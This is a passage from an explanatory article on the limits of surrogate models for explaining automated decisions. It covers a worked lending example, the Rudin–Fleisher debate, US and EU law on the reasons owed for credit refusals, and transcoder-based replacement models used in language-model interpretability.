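All three answers depend on the model's outputs for cases other than Ben's. A contribution requires reference cases, a counterfactual requires an altered case, and sufficiency requires every case that shares certain facts. If an analyst uses the surrogate to work out the answers, those answers describe the surrogate and can be wrong about the formula, even if the two models agree about Ben. If the models agreed on every possible input, all three answers would carry over. But a fidelity test covers only a sample of inputs, and with lower debt,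 Ben would belong to a group that makes up only 25 of every 10,000 applicants.

### Wrong outcomes and inadequate reasons

For Ana, the surrogate predicts the wrong outcome, so it gives no reason for her refusal. The same is true of 75 of the 100 flagged applicants in the earlier example. The lender can at least detect this failure by running both models on each application, and can withhold the surrogate's explanation when the two disagree.

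That check doesn't help Ben or the other 24 flagged applicants with low income and high debt. The outcome is right, and the stated reason is true but incomplete, since income and debt were enough for a refusal. Ben would not learn about the flag, so he could not dispute it if it was a mistake, and he might waste time and money paying down his debt. The overdraft surrogate in the previous section is worse, because the reason it gives for a matching refusal is false.

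To find such cases, an analyst can compare explanations as well as outputs. *Unifying VXAI* describes a method that calculates each factor's contribution in both models for the same inputs, then measures how much the lists of the most important factors overlap. For Ben, the two largest contributions come from the flag and income in the lender's formula but from income and debt in the surrogate, so the overlap is one half, as it is for every other flagged applicant. The overlap is complete for the 9,900 unflagged applicants, so the average is 99.5%, which, like the fidelity score, does not reveal the problem. The review also describes comparing the two models' counterfactuals, which would expose the bad advice about Ben's debt.

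A reason can also be true but too general to fit the person. In the bank example, one leaf of the small tree contains borrowers with no missed payments and debts above 40% of income, so the tree's explanation is the same for all of them. One might have debts of 41% of income and another 95%. Even if debt is the main reason the forest predicts default for both, a small repayment might change the prediction for the first borrower but not for the second.

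*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an extreme example from image recognition. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that a network relied on. For one picture of a dog, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. The maps may correctly show which parts the network used, but they don't explain why it gave one label rather than the other.

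### A tree with 16 leaves has at most 16 reasons

Everyone who reaches a given leaf of a tree has given the same answers to the same questions, so the reason read from that leaf is the same for all of them. A tree with 16 leaves can give at most 16 reasons, whether it describes 1,000 people or 10 million. If half of the leaves end in refusal, there are at most eight reasons for refusal. If a bank makes 200,000 decisions a year, at least one of the 16 leaves would cover 12,500 or more of them.

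The original model can draw many more distinctions. With 20 yes-or-no factors, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible kinds of applicant. A balanced tree with 16 leaves tests four factors for each applicant and ignores the other 16. Each leaf therefore covers $2^{16}$, or 65,536, kinds of applicant, and the original model could treat each kind differently.

A formula can produce a different list of contributions for each person, so this limit does not apply to it. In the lender's surrogate, however, lower debt is still worth the same 80 points to everyone.

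Having few reasons isn't always a fault. The lender's own formula has only two basic grounds for refusal, the flag and the combination of low income with high debt, and a tree with four leaves can represent both. A small number of reasons is also fine when the tree itself makes the decisions. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, show a small tree that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes. A 20-year-old with four prior crimes and a 60-year-old with 15 get the same reason, which is complete in both cases because the tree used nothing else. If the tree were instead a surrogate for another model, that model might have treated these two people very differently.

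### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who also worked on the COMPAS reconstruction, argues that organisations should not use black-box models for high-stakes decisions and explain them afterwards. She writes that such explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation model reproduced everything the original model computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. Otherwise, it is inaccurate for some inputs. Even a model that is right 90% of the time gives wrong explanations for the rest, and people can't know which ones those are. Rudin concludes that they therefore can't trust the explanations or the black box.

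If the 10% figure refers to outputs, the lender can find the disagreements by running both models, so it knows which explanations have the wrong outcome. But some of the other 90% of explanations may also be wrong. Rudin notes separately that an explanation model can match the outputs while using different factors, as the overdraft surrogate did. The rate of bad explanations is therefore at least as high as the rate of disagreement.

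She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would prevent some of the confusion. "The lender refuses nearly everyone with low income and high debt" is a correct summary of the lender's decisions, but it is misleading when the lender gives it to Ben as the whole reason for his refusal.

A perfect surrogate would make the original model unnecessary if "perfect" means that the two agree on every possible input, because the readable surrogate could then make the decisions itself. This doesn't extend to surrogates that are only very close to the original, which can lose its advantage in accuracy, as Eshbaugh found.

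Rudin's recommendation to use a readable model from the start depends on such a model usually being accurate enough. She writes that for structured data with meaningful factors, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. She allows that some high-stakes task might require a black box, but says she has not encountered one. This evidence comes from one researcher's projects, although they cover several fields. If no readable model were accurate enough for some task, her objection to surrogates would still stand, and the organisation would have an accurate model whose individual decisions a surrogate could not explain.

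### The defence of surrogates as idealisations

Scientists often learn from models they know to be false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this to answer what he calls the "rationalization objection". The objection is that explanation models probably provide no significant understanding of the original model, because they compute something different from it and don't match it perfectly. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that the conclusion follows.

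One of Fleisher's examples is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules did not interact. Another is a model of vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which is plainly false of bats, but it still helps to explain how sharing could evolve. False assumptions like these, called idealisations, can make a model simple enough to follow, show which details make no difference, and isolate one causal pattern from many others. Fleisher argues that explanation models can do the same for a black box. His main example is LIME, a local method, so the argument doesn't automatically cover a surrogate for a whole population.

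In the lender's case, leaving out the flag is a good idealisation for the unflagged applicants, whose decisions stay the same. For the flagged applicants, it removes a factor that was enough to refuse them. The gas law has a similar boundary at high pressure, where it becomes inaccurate, but a physicist knows this and can measure the pressure. Ben can't tell from the surrogate that he is outside its boundary, because it doesn't mention the flag.

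Mittelstadt and colleagues had already compared explanation models to scientific models, and reached a less favourable conclusion. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Experts can use such an approximation because they know its limits, but a lay person who receives it as an explanation may be misled. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the philosopher Mary Hesse, who divided a model's properties into those known to match the real thing, those known not to match, and those whose status is unknown. A developer at the lender might know that the surrogate's income term matches the formula and that the flag is missing, but Ben does not know whether any of the terms match.

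Fleisher replies that philosophical accounts of idealisation answer this worry. These accounts show that a false model can provide understanding, but not that it will do so for someone who can't recognise where it is false. Fleisher himself sets a stricter standard for telling people why a lender refused them. If the lender cites low income, he writes, then low income must have driven the decision, or the lender has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. The surrogate cannot guarantee this for Ben. Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle to explanation methods, and he concedes that successful uses of them may be rare at present, partly because different methods often disagree about the same decision.

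### Testing the idealisation

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tries to turn the comparison with science into a test, under which an explanation model can contain falsehoods and still succeed if its distortions suit its purpose. One model that failed was the Dutch health institute RIVM's model of nitrogen pollution, which treated emissions from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and emissions from farms as spreading much further. The shortcut reduced computation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and RIVM later removed it. The surrogate's omission of the flag similarly simplifies the model in a way that disadvantages one group.

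Sullivan proposes three possible rules for testing an idealisation. The "map" rule requires the explanation model $g$ to give the same output as the original $f$ for every input. The "elimination" rule takes any set of factors $Y$ that the explanation treats as irrelevant and requires the original model's decision to stay the same without them:

$$f(X\setminus Y)=f(X)$$

The "prob" rule requires only that another rule hold with a probability above some threshold.

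The lender's surrogate fails the map rule because of applicants like Ana. It also fails the elimination rule for her, since removing the flag changes her refusal to an approval. It passes the elimination rule for Ben, because without the flag his score is 520 and the lender still refuses him, but its implied advice to lower his debt is wrong. The elimination rule can confirm that income and debt were enough for the refusal, but not which changes would reverse it. If people will use an explanation for advice, the lender must also test it by running the original model on the suggested change.

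Both rules hold for 9,925 of the 10,000 applicants, so the surrogate satisfies the prob rule at a threshold of 99%. Sullivan thinks a probabilistic standard could work for finding faults or bias in a model, but points out that a person may want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, extend the analogy with science by treating the surrogate as a theory that its owners must keep correcting. They follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, for whom a good theory must fit all the observations but need not be true about what nobody can observe. The surrogate must reproduce every recorded output of the original model, and its owners must revise it and document the revision whenever it fails to. If the record included Ana's refusal, the lender would have to revise the surrogate until it also predicted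 that refusal.

Their demonstration uses a neural network that classifies abalone, a shellfish, by age from seven measurements. Each rule in the surrogate sets limits on the few measurements that LIME marks as important for a case. The procedure starts with at most three measurements per rule. If two cases have identical values on the chosen measurements but different outputs, it allows one more measurement and rebuilds the surrogate. When a case fits no existing rule and the procedure can't safely widen one, it creates a rule for that case alone. Matching the network perfectly on the record can therefore require more and longer rules, and a rule that covers only one case does little more than restate it.

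This approach avoids one part of Rudin's dilemma because the surrogate is guaranteed to match the original model only on recorded cases, so the original is still needed for new ones. But advice to an applicant usually concerns an unrecorded case, where the surrogate may not match. Requiring matching outputs also wouldn't force a correction in Ben's case, because both models already output a refusal. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that several surrogates can match the original perfectly while using different logic. They suggest also recording evidence such as each factor's importance in each case, and requiring the surrogate to fit it. They do not claim that even this would reveal the model's true reasoning.

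### Which purposes each argument covers

Rudin says her paper mainly concerns high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. Her argument is stronger for the decisions, because a false lead in troubleshooting wastes a developer's time but doesn't deny anyone a loan. She objects that a surrogate gives the developer two models to troubleshoot instead of one. The extra work can still be worthwhile if the surrogate suggests good tests. A surrogate that shows no problem is much weaker evidence than one that shows a problem, because it can miss a fault entirely, as the lender's surrogate would miss a faulty fraud flag.

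Fleisher's defence applies to a reader who wants to understand a model's general behaviour and knows roughly where the surrogate fails. A validator could learn from the lender's surrogate that income and debt determine most decisions, provided that the surrogate's omission of the flag is noted in the accompanying documents. Müller and colleagues intend a similar use when they propose a maintained record that auditors and operators can consult throughout a model's life.

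The defence doesn't extend to claims about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine scientists who train an accurate model, explain it, and treat the explanation as a discovery about nature. They argue that accuracy shows only that the model's predictions match the outcomes, and a faithful explanation shows only how the model works. Even if both were perfect, it wouldn't follow that nature works the way the model does. The explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but the hypothesis needs independent support, such as an experiment or established theory. Similarly, a perfect account of the lender's formula would show that a fraud flag subtracts 200 points, but not that flagged applicants are dishonest or that high debt causes people to default.

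Rudin and Fleisher are closer on the case of a refused applicant than their general positions suggest. Rudin wants explanations to be faithful to what the model computes, and Fleisher requires the stated reason to be the one that drove the decision. Both standards require evidence about how the original model produced that applicant's refusal, and a surrogate's average agreement with the model across all applicants does not provide it.

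## What the law requires when a person is refused

A law on automated decisions can require an organisation to explain how its system works in general, by describing the data it uses and the criteria it applies, or to give the reasons for a particular decision about one person. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi based their 2017 paper *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* on this distinction. They also pointed out that before a decision is made, an organisation can explain only the system.

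A global surrogate explains the system as a whole, so it may satisfy a law that requires a general account, but it is much less suited to a law that requires the reasons for one refusal. Under the second kind of law, the invented lender would have to tell Ben about his fraud flag, and the surrogate has no term for it. American credit law clearly requires reasons for the individual decision. Whether European Union law does too was disputed until a judgment in 2025.

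### The American rule on refused credit

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. Under section 1002.9 of the regulation, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

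The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses someone because of a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it.

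A lender that took its reasons from the overdraft surrogate would name a factor that its model never scored. If it used the surrogate without a flag term, it would omit the principal reason for refusing every flagged applicant. It might also break the rule on automatic refusals, since applicants with a fraud flag are refused whatever their income or debt.

Some lenders combine a score with human judgement, and the reasons must then come from the stage that the applicant failed. Suppose a forest screens applications and a loan officer reviews the ones that pass. A surrogate fitted to the final decisions would blend the two stages, so a reader couldn't tell from it which stage had refused a particular applicant. The analyst would have to fit the surrogate to the forest alone and use it only for applicants the forest refused.

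The American rule otherwise requires little. A lender has to name the factor but not explain how or why it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The factor doesn't have to make sense to the applicant either, so "age of automobile" is acceptable if it was an actual reason. The CFPB considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The lender therefore doesn't have to tell Ben which changes would reverse the decision, or which facts were enough to cause it.

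The reasons also have to explain the model that made the decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it and the key factors that lowered it. According to the CFPB, disclosing those factors does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal. They explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision. A surrogate's factors have a similar weakness, since they explain the surrogate's output rather than the lender's decision.

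### What Ben's notice would have to include

The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable ways to select the principal reasons from a score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average points of all applicants. Either way, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. The lender may use another method if it produces substantially similar results.

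The invented lender's pass mark is 580. Unflagged applicants with low income and low debt score 600, the lowest passing score. The table shows both methods applied to Ben, using the lender's original formula.

| Factor | Ben's points | Average just above the pass mark | Ben's difference | Average of all applicants | Ben's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Debt | −80 | 0 | −80 | −40 | −40 |
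| Fraud flag | −200 | 0 | −200 | −2 | −198 |

The fraud flag comes first under both methods. The second reason is debt under the first method and income under the second, because people just above the pass mark have low incomes too. The lender may use either list. If it applied the methods to the surrogate, the first would give only debt, and the second would give income and then debt. Neither list would include the flag, so the results would not be substantially similar.

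Ana's notice would list one reason, the flag. The surrogate would provide no reason for refusing her, because it gives her 698 points and her income and debt are both better than average.

These errors are more common among refused applicants than the fidelity score suggests. In the earlier example, the surrogate disagreed with the formula on 0.75% of 10,000 applicants, but most of the 10,000 were approved and need no reasons. Of the 2,575 people whom the lender refused, 2,475 had no flag, and the surrogate would give them the same reasons as the formula. The other 100, or 3.9% of those entitled to a notice, would get an incomplete reason or none. An analyst checking whether a surrogate can support refusal notices should therefore test it on refused applicants and compare the reasons as well as the outcomes.

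Both official methods assume that each factor has its own points, as it does in the lender's formula. In a random forest, the effect of income can depend on debt, so there are no fixed points to compare. A lender that uses a forest must first divide the forest's output for each applicant among the factors. Dividing a surrogate's output would be easier, but the resulting reasons would satisfy the rule only if the forest had treated that applicant the same way.

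### The withdrawn circulars and the changes of 2026

In May 2022, the CFPB announced that lenders could not use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not choose reasons from the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if none of them was accurate, according to HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders’ use of A.I*. Lenders had to give the specific reason even if it would surprise or anger the applicant.

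The 2023 circular is relevant to surrogates because a small surrogate tree works much like a checklist. It gives every refused applicant one of a few ready-made reasons, whether or not that reason fits their case.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC (2025)) counts 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, including these two, and advises lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn interpretations in litigation. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit statement that a model's complexity is no excuse, but it did not change Regulation B. A lender must still describe the factors it actually scored, and it cannot comply if its model makes this impossible.

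Regulation B changed in 2026, though not on this point. A final rule of 22 April, summarised on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that harmed a protected group. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to the NCLC. A lawsuit against the rule was still under way in August, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026).

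The bureau may also have returned to the subject of complex models. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 with much the same content as the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. This could be a mix-up, since the numbers and content are similar, and a single column by a company executive is weak evidence that a new circular exists. Lenders' duties under section 1002.9 are the same either way.

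### A refused phone contract in Austria

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the proceedings as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more.

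The company lost in October 2019. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, accepted that the company had done enough. CK then brought her own court action against the City's decision.

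The second court appointed an expert, who said that CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of scores the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court noticed that the information sent to CK showed very good credit standing, whereas the actual profiling had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. It asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

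Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

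Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to have a specific decision explained. They had good grounds, because the regulation mentions such an explanation only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble, and leaves it out of the safeguards listed in Article 22(3). The Court instead reasoned from the purpose of the access right. Article 22(3) lets a person contest an automated decision, and they need to understand the reasons for it to do so effectively.

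### What "actually applied" means for a surrogate

The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to obtain the result, and the person must be able to understand which of her data it used. The Court ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For example, a bank could not meet it by sending an applicant all 500 trees of its random forest. The company must still explain the calculation even if it is complex.

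The judgment does not mention surrogates. It cites official guidelines under which a company should find simple ways to convey the criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm. A surrogate may meet the demand for simplicity, but the account must also describe the procedure that produced the result. The invented lender's surrogate does this for an unflagged applicant with low income and high debt, but not for Ben, because the procedure applied to him included subtracting 200 points for the flag.

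CK's situation was closer to Ana's. The account CK received pointed to a good result, while the company's actual assessment was bad. The Court did not decide whether this contradiction was real, but it ruled that if it was, the company would have to explain the difference and how it had obtained the actual result. Nothing in the judgment indicates that the company used a surrogate, but the same reasoning would apply to a lender that refused Ana and sent her the surrogate's score of 698.

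The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, which American notices don't have to provide. It has to come from the original model, since advice based on the surrogate would be wrong about Ben's debt. It also has to cover combinations of changes, because no single change would reverse his refusal.

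If a company believes that the information an applicant requests contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not permit such a blanket exclusion. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't justify giving the applicant a surrogate and withholding the original model from everyone. An authority that receives the original can check the explanation by running both models on the disputed case.

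Two other EU laws require explanations. Article 86 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A global surrogate might help explain the system's role, but the main elements of Ben's refusal include his flag. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR remains central for fully automated refusals. The new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment and to a human review.

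### Where a general account serves the law

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation that makes automated decisions to tell people about the logic involved when it informs them how it uses their data. These duties arise before there is any decision to explain, so the organisation can only describe the system. A surrogate can help the lender draft a sentence such as "we refuse most applicants who have low income and high debt", but the lender would have to add the fraud flag from its own knowledge of the model. The Court treats these duties and the right of access as parts of a whole, so an organisation would be unwise to assume that its advance notice can be less truthful than its later explanation.

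Supervisors also need to understand a model as a whole. The GDPR lets data-protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work, and the financial authorities described earlier expect banks to document a model's logic and limitations. The national association of American state examiners released a supervisory framework for AI in September 2026, according to Ballard Spahr. A surrogate can show all these supervisors the model's main patterns if the documentation states the surrogate's fidelity, the population used to measure it, and the cases where the surrogate fails. Supervisors can then investigate those cases in the original model.

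A surrogate can hide a gap between groups, as the invented lender's surrogate did, so it is a poor way to measure unequal treatment even though that is a question about the whole system. The 2026 changes to Regulation B make such a gap less important under federal credit law, but according to Ballard Spahr's August update, Illinois has enacted its own standard for credit decisions with unequal effects. An examiner applying such a standard should calculate refusal rates from the lender's actual decisions.

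## Simplified stand-ins for large neural networks

A credit model may have 20 named factors, and a short decision tree can split on any of them. A language model receives text, which it splits into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for each token that might come next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten tokens, and the effect of a word such as "not" depends on the words around it. A tree that split on the seventh token would explain almost nothing. Researchers therefore often simplify the network's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. They then run the network with the simplified states in place of the originals.

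The simplified network is still a surrogate, and researchers can count how often it agrees with the original, as they would with a tree. It also keeps most of the original's design, but early experiments on small networks suggested that this similarity does not reliably make it a safer guide to how the original works.

### Simplifying the states inside a network

Most language models are transformers, whose layers each have two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. For attention, the network computes two lists of numbers at every position, a query $q$ and a key $k$. Leaving aside a scaling constant, position $i$ takes information from position $j$ with the weight

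$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

The weight is large when the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ point in similar directions. For example, if the network has to close a bracket, the current query should match the key of the bracket that is still open.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of simplifying this step. One uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions along which the queries and keys vary most, and keeps only the first few. Another sorts the queries and keys into clusters and replaces each with the centre of its nearest cluster. The researchers calculated the directions and clusters from 1,000 training sequences. The third, one-hot attention, gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position and needs no data.

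A direction that matters only for rare inputs adds little to the total variance, so it is unlikely to be among the first few that SVD returns. The variance shares had the same weakness, which made the lender's fraud flag look minor.

### Brackets and computer code

The first networks in the study learned to predict the next symbol in strings of correctly nested brackets, such as {[]()}. The 200,000 training strings used 20 types of bracket and had at most ten levels of nesting. Each network had two layers and internal states of 32 numbers. In the test, it had to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

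| Test strings | Original network | Version with reduced states | Version with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns, different bracket types | Perfect accuracy | Nearly 100% agreement with only four dimensions | Close match |
| New patterns | Nearly perfect accuracy | Considerable disagreement | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% accuracy | Errors at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeds (eight dimensions) | Slightly more accurate than the original |

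An analyst who tested only familiar patterns would conclude that four of the 32 dimensions contained everything important. The familiar test strings also had at most 30 symbols, so length might have caused the disagreement on new patterns. Friedman and colleagues therefore tested short and long strings separately. The simplified networks still picked out the wrong brackets in new strings of 32 symbols or fewer.

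When the simplified network made an error, it usually looked at a position an even number of places from the right one. The simplification kept one of the strongest directions in the original network's states, which records whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but lost some of the finer information that the original used to choose among the remaining brackets.

One-hot attention would make the original model look better than it is, whereas the reduced states would make it look worse. At great depths, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest weight but spread too much of the remaining weight over other brackets, so its prediction was wrong. One-hot attention removes that remaining weight, so an analyst who relied on this version would expect the original to succeed in cases where it fails.

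The second experiment used four-layer networks trained to predict the next character in 202,395 functions written in Java. Each layer had four attention heads, which are copies of the attention step that run in parallel. The researchers used SVD to simplify one head at a time. Where the original network predicted correctly, the simplified network agreed with it more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket.

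The largest gaps appeared when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the new languages. This head seems to be an "induction head", which looks for an earlier occurrence of the same text and helps to copy what came next. An analyst would have known from the 75% that something was missing. The bracket result is more worrying because agreement on familiar data was almost perfect.

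Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data would close some of the gaps. Some might remain, because SVD would still discard an important property if the network represents it weakly. They also stress that their networks were small and that they simplified only one component at a time. They write that simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger discrepancies. Later researchers replaced far more of much larger models.

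### Replacement models built from transcoders

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and the methods for separating the concepts.

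One such method uses a transcoder, a simple network with a very large number of units that learns to reproduce the output of an MLP while using only a few units at a time. Researchers call these units "features", although they are not input factors like income or debt. To interpret a unit, researchers read the passages of text that activate it most strongly. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a way to trace computations through transcoders and applied it to language models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

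Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each unit reads the network's state $x$ at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

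Here $a^\ell$ contains the activations of the units at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates the MLP's output $y^\ell$. The JumpReLU function sets a unit to zero unless its input passes a threshold. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$ plus a penalty for active units, much as an analyst fitting a surrogate tree balances its disagreement with the original model against its number of leaves.

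The researchers trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million units, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million units, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

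Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's output, while the attention layers run normally, produces a replacement model that can process any prompt. This is the closest counterpart to a global surrogate. The research model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Small errors accumulate because an error in one layer alters the state that reaches the next, and the transcoder was never trained on such altered states.

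The 50% figure comes from a fairly hard test. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts for which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so easy continuations did not raise the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives about 50% as the agreement rate for full replacement.

Agreement can be much higher on narrower tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a model with 0.6 billion weights and its replacement, on prompts from the stages of a memory task. The 50% and 98.7% figures come from different models, transcoders and prompts, so they don't show that replacement models have improved.

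### Restoring the exact output for one prompt

A replacement that disagrees with the original on half of the test prompts is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Researchers therefore build a second version for each prompt that they want to study. Goodfire, an interpretability company that replicated the method on a simple mechanism, calls the first version the full replacement model and the second the local one. Building the local version takes four steps:

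1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its internal states, attention weights, normalisation factors (the numbers it uses to rescale its states) and MLP outputs $y$.
2. Run the transcoder on the saved states to get a reconstruction $\hat{y}$ for every layer and token.
3. Subtract each reconstruction from the true output to get an error term, $e=y-\hat{y}$.
4. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, keep the saved attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, and add each error term back at its own layer and token.

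Since $\hat{y}+e=y$, every layer receives exactly the state that it received in the original, so errors can't accumulate. The final probabilities are identical too.

This match is not evidence of the transcoder's quality, because the error terms guarantee a match however good or bad the transcoder is. A transcoder that always output zero would also match perfectly, with $e$ equal to the whole MLP output. The error terms are also specific to the input, so the local version behaves identically to the original only on that one prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

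Researchers use the local version to draw an attribution graph, which shows how tokens and active units contribute to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues gave the research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the invented acronym with "DAG". In the graph, paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through units that promote each word's first letter, and then to units that promote "DAG". The error terms appear as nodes with only outgoing arrows. They affect the answer, but the graph doesn't show what caused them or what they represent.

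Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on these error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that researchers can trace back to the prompt through readable units alone. The completeness score, which is more lenient, averages the share of each node's incoming influence that does not come directly from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes that affect the answer more.

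Later projects report higher scores on at least one of these measures. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open software library for training cross-layer transcoders and gives results for the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) changes how a transcoder divides its limited number of active units among the layers, and compares four designs on 100 prompts.

| Work | Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score |
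|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Separate for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *CLT-Forge* | Cross-layer | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Best of four designs | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Scores from different studies are not directly comparable because their set-ups differ. Within each study, a replacement score of 0.61 means that 39% of the influence on the answer starts at an error node.

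Making a graph small enough to read leaves even more unexplained. For another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues produced a graph with 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. Their default setting cut the graph to 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70.

### Why a recorded residual is not an explanation

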